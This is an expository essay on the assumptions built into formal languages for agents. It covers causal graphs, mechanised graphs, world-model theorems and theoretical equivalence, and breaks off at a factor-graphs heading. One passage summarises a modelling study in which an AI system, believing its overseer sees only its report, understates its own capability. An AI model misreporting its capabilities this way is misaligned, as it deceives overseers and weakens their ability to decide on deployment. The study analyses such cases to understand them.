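# What causal graphs, factor graphs, coalgebras, polynomial functors and open games assume about agents

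## How a mathematical language can carry assumptions about agents

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically what agents are and how they reason, choose and persist. Most writers start by loosely defining an agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People are agents, chess programs arguably are, and thermostats are a borderline case that philosophers and engineers often discuss. Interest in the subject has grown with AI, because anyone who wants to guarantee that a machine will pursue some goals and not others must first say what it means for a machine to have a goal.

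To prove anything about agents, a researcher has to describe them in a formalism, a mathematical language with its own basic objects, rules for combining them and criterion for when two descriptions count as the same. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables influence which. A factor graph shows how a probability distribution splits into factors that each involve only some of the variables. A coalgebra describes a system by what can be observed in each state and which states can come next. A polynomial functor lists a system's possible outputs, each with its own set of possible inputs, and an open game is a fragment of a game with places where other fragments can attach. The choice among these formalisms is sometimes only a matter of notation, but it can also carry assumptions about agents. For example, drawing a causal graph requires choosing the variables, and that choice can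 settle where the agent stops and the world begins before any theorem is stated.

### Why a definition is wanted, and why it is hard

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a delivery drone to argue that safety depends on both goals and beliefs. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map labels a highway as the customer's address. Levine therefore asks for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in a running system, or to find that it has none.

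Informal definitions of an agent mostly agree, but they are hard to turn into mathematics. A typical one, from *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), is that an agent is a distinguished entity inside a strictly larger system, exhibiting perception, action and goal-directedness. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) breaks an agent into components that include goals, memory and a generator of policies. It leaves open how to represent the agent's observations and what it means for a goal to be satisfied, and lists a rigorous model among the problems still to solve. The phrase "distinguished entity" leaves a similar gap, because someone has to decide which part of the system is the agent.

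Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters in *Embedded Agency* to explain why this is harder than it sounds. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, she can't fit an accurate model of the world in her head, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

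Most existing theory describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant call such models "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in, but it is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of them. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and modify itself, and has parts similar to the environment's. Of these properties, the lack of channels causes the most difficulty in choosing a formalism, because modellers usually start by naming the inputs and outputs.

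Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that nobody can measure a system's agency without first adopting a reference frame. A frame consists of a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for judging whether the system originates its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The principle for goals is needed because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The choice of boundary also matters. If a learning program processes its observations through a neural network, the boundary can enclose the whole network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy change with that choice.

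Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is informal. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good, and they themselves suggest that frames might be chosen by their predictive power. Still, it is hard to deny the more modest point that some commitments have to be in place before the question "is this an agent?" has an answer.

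### A thermostat in a room

In a small example, a room is either cold or warm, and a thermostat turns a heater on or off. A set is a collection of things, and this example has two sets, {cold, warm} and {on, off}. A function assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. A rule for the thermostat is therefore a function from {cold, warm} to {on, off}, and there are four such functions: always on, always off, on if cold and off if warm, and off if cold and on if warm.

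The room responds partly by chance. A conditional probability, written P(x | y), is the probability of x given y. If the room is cold, the probability that it is warm at the next step is 0.9 with the heater on and 0.1 with it off. If the room is already warm, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8. Warmth at the next step adds 1 to the payoff, and having the heater on subtracts 0.3. The expected payoff of a setting is therefore the probability of warmth at the next step, minus 0.3 if the heater is on.

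| Room now | Setting | Chance of warmth next | Expected payoff | Chance, rewired | Payoff, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| cold | off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| warm | on | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| warm | off | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a cold room, "on" scores 0.6 and "off" scores 0.1. In a warm room, the heater adds only 0.15 to the chance of warmth, less than the 0.3 penalty for running it, so "off" scores 0.8 and "on" scores 0.65. The best one-step rule is therefore on if cold and off if warm, which is roughly what real thermostats do. This rule is also the best in the long run, averaging about 0.76 per step, compared with about 0.65 for the next best rule, always on.

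Now suppose that an electrician crosses the wires, so that "on" and "off" swap effects, while the charge of 0.3 stays with "on". The last two columns show that "always off" is now the best rule, at 0.9 in a cold room and 0.95 in a warm one. A thermostat that keeps its old rule switches to "on" in a cold room, which now produces almost no heat, so the room takes ten steps on average to warm up. Levine describes a similar case in which a thermostat's output goes to an air conditioner, so the device calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. Levine argues that a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed, and that something that kept succeeding across such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what.

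The table also contains more than anyone could learn by watching a thermostat that follows the best rule, because that thermostat never turns the heater on in a warm room. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(x | y) = P(x and y) / P(y), gives 0/0 for "warm next, given warm now and heater on". The 0.95 has to come from somewhere else, such as an engineer's knowledge of heaters or an experiment.

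This is a small nuisance for an outside observer, but Demski and Garrabrant show that it is a serious problem for an agent that knows its own rule and wants to work out what would happen if it broke that rule. They also show that replacing probability with proof does not remove the problem. Their example is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it takes the $5, then "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $10 brings nothing. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So the agent, given enough time, finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes what it proved true.

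### State, interface and composition

Formalisms for agents differ most usefully on three points, and the thermostat has something to show on each.

State is what a system carries from one moment to the next that affects its later behaviour. The room has a state, cold or warm, but the thermostat has none because its output depends only on the current reading. A thermostat that waited for two cold readings in a row would have to store the previous reading, and that stored reading would be its state.

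A system's interface is the set of inputs it can receive and outputs it can give, so it defines the system's boundary with the world. The thermostat takes in "cold" or "warm" and gives out "on" or "off", and the room does the opposite. Someone else might count the heater as part of the thermostat. The output is then heat, and the crossed wires are a fault inside the agent instead of a change in its environment. Two people could agree on every physical fact about the room and still disagree about whether the agent or its environment had changed. Different accounts of what goals are can assume the same boundary. Levine describes one account in which an agent maximises expected utility and another in which it tries to make its own predictions come true, and both start from the same fixed sets of world states, observations and actions.

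Composition is the rule for combining descriptions of parts into a description of the whole. In this example, the room's output feeds into the thermostat and the thermostat's output feeds back into the room. The result is a system with no inputs, which goes from cold to warm with probability 0.9 and stays warm with probability 0.8. Composing this system with itself gives the probability that a cold room is warm two steps later, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.81. But the combined description no longer mentions "on" and "off", and 0.9 and 0.8 alone do not show whether the room contains a thermostat or warms up by itself. It therefore matters whether a formalism keeps a record of the parts after joining them.

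### What a language commits its users to

*On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) gives philosophers a standard way to tell which things must exist for a theory to be true. Names are a poor guide, because "Pegasus does not exist" is meaningful and true even though there is no Pegasus. Quine looked instead at the variables behind words like "something" and "everything". His slogan, "To be is to be the value of a variable," means that a theory carries an ontological commitment to whatever those variables must range over for the theory to be true.

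"Some dogs are white" requires white dogs to exist, but not a further thing called whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires species to exist, even though they are abstract, at least until someone finds a paraphrase that refers only to animals.

The same exercise works for the thermostat. The the claim "in a cold room, on does better than off" requires only that room states and switch settings exist. The claim "some rule does better than every other rule" ranges over rules, which are functions from room states to switch settings, so it requires that functions exist too. In this example, we can paraphrase the second claim to avoid mentioning rules by comparing the settings separately for each room state.

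Quine held that his test shows what a theory implies there is but does not settle which theory to accept. For that choice, he recommended "tolerance and an experimental spirit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* adds that the test applies only to interpreted theories, which are sets of sentences with definite meanings. An uninterpreted theory has no commitments. A formalism is a language in which one can write many theories, so Quine's test applies to it only indirectly. The same entry distinguishes ontological commitments from ideological ones, Quine's term for the concepts a theory can express.

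To extend the idea from sentences to formalisms, one can ask what must exist for statements in the language to be true, what a user must supply before making any statement, and what a user cannot state. In the thermostat table, the claim that one rule is best can be true only if there are rules. A user must supply the two sets, {cold, warm} and {on, off}, before filling in any numbers. The table also cannot represent a heater that melts the thermostat, a small version of Emmy's predicament, because no row describes a world in which the set of settings has changed.

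This is looser than Quine's test, and it would be easy to overuse. An engineer can list two states without denying that rooms have more than two temperatures. A requirement of this kind is worth calling a commitment when conclusions depend on it, for instance when listing different states would change which systems count as agents.

### When two theories are one theory in two notations

When two formalisms carry different assumptions, they may really disagree or only sound different. Philosophers of physics have studied this question under the name theoretical equivalence. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) defines equivalent theories as ones that disagree only verbally. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) gives the easy example of Newton's *Principia* in Latin and in English.

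There are several standards of equivalence besides translation. Empirical equivalence requires that two theories make the same predictions wherever they apply. Most philosophers consider it necessary for equivalence, and some in the twentieth century considered it sufficient. Weatherall's counterexample to its sufficiency is Bohmian mechanics, which arguably makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory, although its particles always have definite positions and those of the standard theory do not. Definitional equivalence is stricter. It requires each theory to be able to define the other's vocabulary so that the two theories, enlarged with these definitions, prove exactly the same sentences. This works well in formal logic but badly in physics, where it is often unclear what a theory's vocabulary is. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, also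 finds it too strict, because it counts Euclidean geometry built from points and Euclidean geometry built from lines as different theories.

Barrett's preferred standard uses category theory, as do several of the formalisms for agents. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow, and when there are three or more, how they are grouped doesn't affect the result. Every object also has an arrow to itself that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Sets form a category with functions as arrows. Finite sets also form a category with chance rules as arrows, where a chance rule from X to Y gives each member of X a probability distribution over Y. The thermostat calculation that gave 0.81 composed two arrows of this second category.

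A functor is a translation from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows and respects composition. For example, one functor turns each function between finite sets into a chance rule that gives the function's output probability 1. This functor is "faithful", meaning that it sends different functions to different chance rules, and it reaches every object. But it misses some arrows, so it is not "full": no function behaves like a heater that works nine times in ten. Two categories are equivalent when some functor between them is faithful and full and reaches every object up to isomorphism, a perfect two-way match. Barrett's standard requires such a functor between the models of two theories, and the functor must also preserve their empirical content.

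The disputed case is Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics. A Lagrangian model describes a body's state by its position and velocity and derives its motion from a function L. A Hamiltonian model uses position and momentum, and derives the motion from the energy H. For a body of mass m on a line with potential energy V(x), L = ½mv² − V(x) and H = p²/2m + V(x), where p = mv, and both give the same trajectories. Textbooks usually treat the two as one theory. Curiel (2014), in *Classical mechanics is Lagrangian; It is not Hamiltonian*, argues that their underlying geometrical structures differ and that the Lagrangian structure is more natural for classical systems. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, also describes mathematical and metaphysical differences that may be large enough to make them distinct theories.

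Barrett shows that both camps can be right. The two theories are equivalent if the arrows between models have to preserve the functions L and H, along with the way each state splits into a position and a velocity or momentum. They are not equivalent if Hamiltonian mechanics takes its more general form, on spaces that need no such split, because some Hamiltonian models then have no Lagrangian counterpart. They are also not equivalent if the arrows have to preserve the split and the motion but not L and H. For example, free particles of mass 1 and mass 2 behave identically when described by position and velocity, since each keeps its velocity, but differently when described by position and momentum, since the same momentum moves the heavier one at half the speed.

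All of this holds only for "hyperregular" models, in which velocities and momenta correspond one to one. *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* (Bradley, 2025) extends the positive result to gauge theories, whose equations leave some variables undetermined, but only after reformulating both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian sides to remove the redundancy.

*Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024) treats categorical equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for two theories to be equivalent, on the grounds that a category without an interpretation is only a bunch of arrows. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) holds that theories which disagree over ontology should not count as equivalent, which makes Quine's question relevant again.

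Whether two descriptions of a thermostat are the same depends on what a translation between them has to preserve. It might have to preserve only the behaviour, or also the states behind it, the thermostat's boundary, and the way its parts fit together. Someone has to choose among these before category theory can check the translation.

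## Causal graphs: an agent is something that would act differently if its actions had other effects

Causal models describe which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed part of a system. For example, they can describe what a heater would do in a warm room, which we can't learn just by watching a well-set thermostat. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use causal models to define agency. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change the rule it follows.

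### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, contains endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which it treats as noise. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other endogenous variables and a noise term. The noise terms are drawn from a probability distribution. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second one's equation depends on the first. If no path of arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

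One step of the thermostat is modelled with three endogenous variables: the room now (R1), the heater setting (H) and the room at the next step (R2). The equation for H is the device's rule, "on" if R1 is cold and "off" if it is warm. The equation for R2 makes the room warm if a random number E between 0 and 1 is below the chance of warmth given R1 and H, which is 0.9 for a cold room with the heater on. The graph has arrows from R1 to H, R1 to R2 and H to R2.

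An intervention, written do(H = on), replaces the equation for H with "H = on". The equation for R2 doesn't change, so P(R2 = warm | R1 = warm, do(H = on)) is well defined. It is 0.95, because the modeller wrote that number into the equation. A "soft" intervention replaces an equation with another equation instead of a constant. For example, crossing the heater's wires is a soft intervention on R2.

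We can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions about particular cases. Suppose a cold room became warm with the heater on, and we want to know whether it would have warmed without it. We know that E was below 0.9, and the room would have warmed without heat only if E was below 0.1, so the probability that it would have warmed anyway is 1/9. But we could instead write the equation so that an unheated cold room warms when E is above 0.9. Every probability in the thermostat's table would stay the same, but the room would certainly not have warmed without the heater. Knowing the effects of every possible intervention is therefore not always enough to answer a counterfactual question.

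### Why the loop has to be unrolled

A thermostat and its room form a feedback loop, which a DAG cannot contain. Suppose a simplified heater never fails, so the room is warm exactly when the heater is on, and the thermostat turns the heater on exactly when the room is cold. If the room (R) and the heater (H) each have a single value, the working thermostat's equations have no solution, because a cold room turns the heater on, which makes the room warm, which turns the heater off, which makes the room cold. If crossed wires make the room warm exactly when the heater is off, the equations have two solutions, warm with the heater off and cold with the heater on.

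The usual remedy is to give each moment its own copy of every variable. The graph then runs from R1 to H1 to R2 to H2 to R3, with further arrows from each room variable to the next, and no arrow points back in time. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) keeps the cycles instead. A solution is a fixed point, a set of values that the equations return unchanged. The modeller must also supply an equilibrium concept and a rule for selecting among equilibria. This seems reasonable for players who have settled into stable strategies, but it suits a thermostat badly, since a thermostat works by switching back and forth.

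Causal graphs also have no separate notion of state. In the unrolled graph, R2 carries information from one step to the next, but it is a variable like any other. For a thermostat that waits for two cold readings, one modeller might draw an extra arrow from R1 to H2, and another might add a variable for the stored reading. Both graphs predict the same switching, so the choice matters only if someone wants to intervene on the stored reading.

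### Influence diagrams and causal games

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of variable: chance, decision and utility. A DeepMind summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), shows a one-step example, with a circle for the initial state, a square for the action, a circle for the next state and a diamond for the reward. The thermostat can be drawn the same way, with circles for R1 and R2, a square for H and a diamond for the payoff U. A dotted arrow from R1 to H means that the device can sense the room's condition when it acts. Solid arrows run from R1 and H to R2. Solid arrows also run from R2 and H to U, because warmth adds to the payoff and running the heater subtracts from it.

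The square, which represents a decision, has no equation until a decision-maker supplies a decision rule. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model with an expected utility. A causal game has several decision-makers, and its game graph uses a different colour for each decision-maker's decisions and utilities.

But a modeller who draws H as a square has already treated the thermostat as a decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues observe that analysts of AI systems often assume such a diagram without much justification, and that mistakes in it lead to mistakes about safety. They therefore look for experiments that a modeller could use to determine which nodes should be squares.

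### How to find a decision by experiment

Kenton and colleagues start from Daniel Dennett's view that agents are "moved by reasons". A firm, for example, sets a price because it expects a profit, and would set another price if its customers were less willing to pay. To express this in a graph, they pair every ordinary ("object-level") variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its parents. In the resulting mechanised causal graph, mechanisms can influence one another, and the arrows between them are used to identify agents.

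The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Going right succeeds if the mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30.

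The mechanism of X is the number p, the mechanism of U is the number q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule. Changing p or q can change which way the mouse should go:

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best direction flips whenever one of the two numbers crosses a half. A mouse that knows about the change will switch direction too. An experimenter can detect this by holding every variable fixed except two, varying one of them, and checking whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives the whole mechanised graph. For the mouse, the graph includes arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D.

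The mouse has to be aware of the change for this to work. Kenton and colleagues model this awareness by imagining that the mouse plays many times. Changing the ice in every round intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from the change. Pushing the mouse left in one round, after it has finished learning, intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To distinguish the two kinds of response, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it remains when the experimenter cuts W off from everything downstream of it, and disappears when the experimenter cuts V off from everything downstream of it. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. It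 remains after the first cut because nothing lies downstream of U, and it disappears after the second because the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was if its choice had no effect on its position. The arrow from the ice's mechanism fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if it got cheese equally often wherever it ended up.

The agency-identification algorithm then builds the game graph from these edges. A variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge is a decision, one whose mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge is a utility, and every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D becomes a square, U a diamond and X a circle.

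### The correctness theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure returns exactly the right game graph under five assumptions:

1. Causal paths from an agent's decisions to its utilities join them into a single connected group, and these groups do not overlap between agents.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best response in every situation it could face.
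3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so an irrelevant change never makes them switch rules.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. By intervening on a variable's mechanism, the experimenter can make the variable any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof uses the fifth assumption to build a test. Take a decision D with a path to a utility U. The experimenter makes every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0. The agent picks 1. When the experimenter inverts the last step, the agent picks 0, which reveals the terminal edge. Conversely, suppose W is not a utility and the experimenter has cut it off from everything downstream. Changes to W's mechanism then can't affect anyone's payoff, so under the tie-breaking rule no agent responds to them.

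The theorem assumes that the system is already a causal game whose players optimise. It shows that the experiments recover the right labels in such a system, which is a weaker result than showing that they detect agents in real systems. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the algorithm finds every decision but may also identify some that aren't there.

Kenton and colleagues also give two cases where the first assumption fails. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it does not know, and both have the same utility. The algorithm merges them into one agent. In the other case, each of two players affects only the other's utility, and the first player can benefit from its own move only through the second player's rule. The algorithm labels the first player's decision and utility as chance. In both cases, they think the mechanised graph is right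 and the error occurs in converting it to the game graph.

A third algorithm translates from game graphs to mechanised graphs. It adds an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule whenever information about that mechanism could change which rule is best. Under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. The round trip that starts from a mechanised graph also requires every mechanism that responds to another to have an incoming terminal edge, because a game graph cannot represent other links between mechanisms.

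This loss can change a safety analysis. An earlier proposal would reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, so that the recommender would gain nothing by shifting those opinions. The game graph seems to support this. But if the designers trained the model on past clicks, then how users respond to recommendations affects the predictions, and through them the recommender's rule. The mechanised graph contains this path, while the game graph is the same however they built the model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis based on the game graph is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

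### The thermostat, the trained policy and the rock

The electrician who crosses the wires intervenes on the mechanism of R2 in the thermostat's causal graph. The best rule is then "always off", but the installed device keeps its old rule, so no arrow runs from the mechanism of R2 to the mechanism of H. H is therefore a chance variable, and the thermostat is not an agent.

The verdict changes if the system includes the thermostat's designer. A designer who knew about the wiring would have built a different device, so the arrow appears. This arrow isn't terminal, because a designer whose payoff did not depend on the room or the setting would ignore the wiring. The terminal arrow comes from the payoff's mechanism. If running the heater cost nothing, for example, the designer would build a thermostat that always kept it on. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore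 an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same two verdicts for a heater that someone has altered to cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because retraining in a changed environment would generally produce a different policy. The finished policy generally does not, because its rule for choosing actions is fixed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent either. Kenton and colleagues see this as an advantage over definitions based only on what a system actually does, which can make a lucky fit look like a purpose.

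One objection is that it is odd to call "the thermostat with its designer" an agent, and that all the agency in it may belong to the designer. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That is plausible for thermostats, but it leaves open how far back to look. The rock would pass the test together with a plumber who had picked it to fit the pipe, and a knee-jerk reflex would pass together with the evolution that shaped it. The test gives a definite answer only after someone has decided which history belongs to the system.

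### What the modeller has to supply

A modeller has to choose the variables before drawing a causal graph. Kenton and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without correctness, the blueprint is a decision whose utility is the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. They advise modellers to choose variables that they can measure and set, whose values cover every possibility without overlapping, and that do not logically constrain one another. This advice is sensible, but all three thermometer graphs seem to satisfy it, so it does not settle which one to use. Factored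 sets are one attempt to avoid taking the variables as given.

Interventions have to be well defined for mechanisms as well as for ordinary variables. It's clear how to set a heater to "on", but less clear how to set the rule by which a person makes decisions. Kenton and colleagues address this by deriving the arrows between mechanisms from repeated play. In their example, a learner repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward. Its rule in the second round depends on what it did and received in the first, and therefore on how the rewards worked in that round. If the modeller drops the first round's outcomes and merges the two copies of each mechanism, the result is a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the learner's rule. The arrows between mechanisms therefore summarise learning. This works well when rules change slowly between rounds, but it doesn't fit someone who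 rethinks their whole policy halfway through a round.

Arrows between mechanisms also break a common rule of causal modelling, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. For instance, altitude affects air temperature in the same way whatever the altitudes in a country are. Kenton and colleagues show that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule, because an agent adapts its rule to other mechanisms. They also allow cycles among mechanisms, because each player's rule in a game may depend on the other's. The object-level graph must still have no cycles, and they assume the equations for the mechanisms have a single solution, although many games have several equilibria.

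In this language, an agent's boundary is only a labelling of nodes. The agent consists of the squares and diamonds of one colour and nothing else. The number of agents can depend on the graph's level of detail. In a common type of reinforcement learning system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward they will bring. If the graph has variables for both, the algorithm finds two agents with different utilities. A coarser graph of the same system has one agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate.

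Composing standard influence models takes extra work, because each model needs a probability distribution for every variable that has no parents and so can't leave an input open for another model to fill. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, allow open inputs and join models where they share a variable. In their example, a consumer lives for two periods, and savings at the end of the first period belong to both parts of the model. One can solve the second period for every possible amount of savings, then use the result to solve the first. One could chain single steps of the thermostat in the same way, by identifying the next room of one step with the current room of the following one. So far, Benthall and Lujan define this kind of composition for a single agent. Gao (2022) notes in *Functorial Causal Models* that structural causal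 models, though built from smaller units, do not fully express how different models relate to one another, and uses functors to describe those relations.

### What a capable agent must encode about the world

Researchers have also used this language to prove theorems about agents in general. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned how the environment works. They consider influence diagrams with one decision and one utility. The agent is told how the environment has changed and chooses a decision rule without further training. The changes are "local" interventions, which alter a variable's value without reference to any other variable, and random mixtures of these.

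A bet on the temperature shows how an agent's choices can reveal what it knows. Suppose that a room is warm with probability 0.8, and an agent that cannot affect it earns 1 for guessing correctly whether it is warm. Suppose the agent then learns that, with probability r, an engineer will make the room cold before the guess. The chance of warmth falls to 0.8 × (1 − r), so a good guesser switches from "warm" to "cold" at r = 0.375, where that chance is a half. An outsider who sees where the switch happens can work out the 0.8. Richens and Everitt generalise this method, using the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes to recover both the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility.

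The recovery is exact for almost all diagrams if the agent's choices are optimal. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, for example ones that make a variable change how spread out the payoff is without changing its average. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal rules.

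The theorem assumes that the agent can handle local interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a strong assumption. It also requires that the decision does not influence the utility through its effects on the environment. This excludes the thermostat, whose purpose is to change the room's temperature, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Finally, the theorem assumes that the world is a causal network over a given set of variables, so it shows what robust agents encode about such a world but can't be used to argue that causal graphs are the right language for describing it.

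Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment, in which every state is reachable from every other, and receives goals made up of sequences of steps. If it can pursue sequences of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then its policy determines each transition probability P to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). The thermostat's room satisfies the conditions on the environment. A heated cold room becomes warm with probability 0.9, and the policy of an optimal agent with n = 101 must encode that probability to within about 0.04. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the margin widens to 0.06.

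In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. One might be to heat a cold room 100 times and have it become warm at most k times, and the other to have it become warm more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals the probability that heating makes the room warm. This method fails when the agent only looks one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. For example, a one-step agent that wants a cold room to become warm would heat it whether the chances of success were 0.9 with heating and 0.1 without, or 0.6 and 0.5, so its choice doesn't distinguish the two cases.

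In experiments with randomly generated environments of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. If the state consists of two variables that change together, an agent can plan without knowing which influences the other, but it may need to know this when someone intervenes on one of them.

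Richens and colleagues prove that the policy holds enough information for an outsider to reconstruct the model, so "contain" is a slightly strong word. They say explicitly that the result doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average over the test goals. When an agent sees only part of the state, good average performance no longer determines the transition probabilities, but it does require a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, at least where the tasks test the difference. Nayebi also shows that the recovered model covers interventions but not counterfactuals, for the reason illustrated earlier by the two versions of the heater equation.

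### Players who disagree about what causes what

Ordinary causal games assume that all players know the true game graph, know that the others know it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system that reports its own capability as high or low. The human can see the true capability and wants to deploy an honest system. The system believes that the human can see only its report and that the human wants to avoid deploying a capable system. A highly capable system therefore reports low capability, and the human refuses to deploy it because it lied. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as either player sees it.

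Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with a set of diagrams and attach to each one the players' beliefs about which diagram is correct. They prove that Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, still exist. But they argue that these equilibria can prescribe strange behaviour when players have inconsistent beliefs, because players no longer treat one another as rational. They prefer to cut off the chain of beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth, solve the deepest level, and work upwards. The model is no longer a single graph, which suggests that causal graphs represent an agent's view of the world more easily than its view of other agents' views.

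*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) takes a simpler approach. The players agree on a list of possible causal graphs and have private beliefs about which one is true. In the paper's example of an attacker and a defender, uncertainty about the graph affects only the payoffs, so an ordinary game with uncertain payoffs would model the example about as well.

Assuming that agents choose best responses causes a further problem. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) gives players different levels of causal reasoning and finds that this makes no strategic difference if they can compute equilibria and respond optimally to the moves they see. It raises the objection that this result is circular, since the definition of equilibrium already includes optimal responses. It answers that the flaw is in Nash equilibrium and its refinements, and that modelling players built on language models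 will require accounts of learning or of lasting limits on rationality. The problem also affects the test of agency, because the correctness theorem assumes that players always respond optimally.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies a single agent that is unsure which causal model is true and updates its beliefs as it acts. The agent reaches a steady state when the action it chooses based on its beliefs has results that fit those beliefs, which may still be false. For example, a homeowner who thinks that running the heater in a warm room would trip the fuse will never run it there, and so will never find out whether it would.

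## Factor graphs: an agent is a probability model in which goals and actions are inferred

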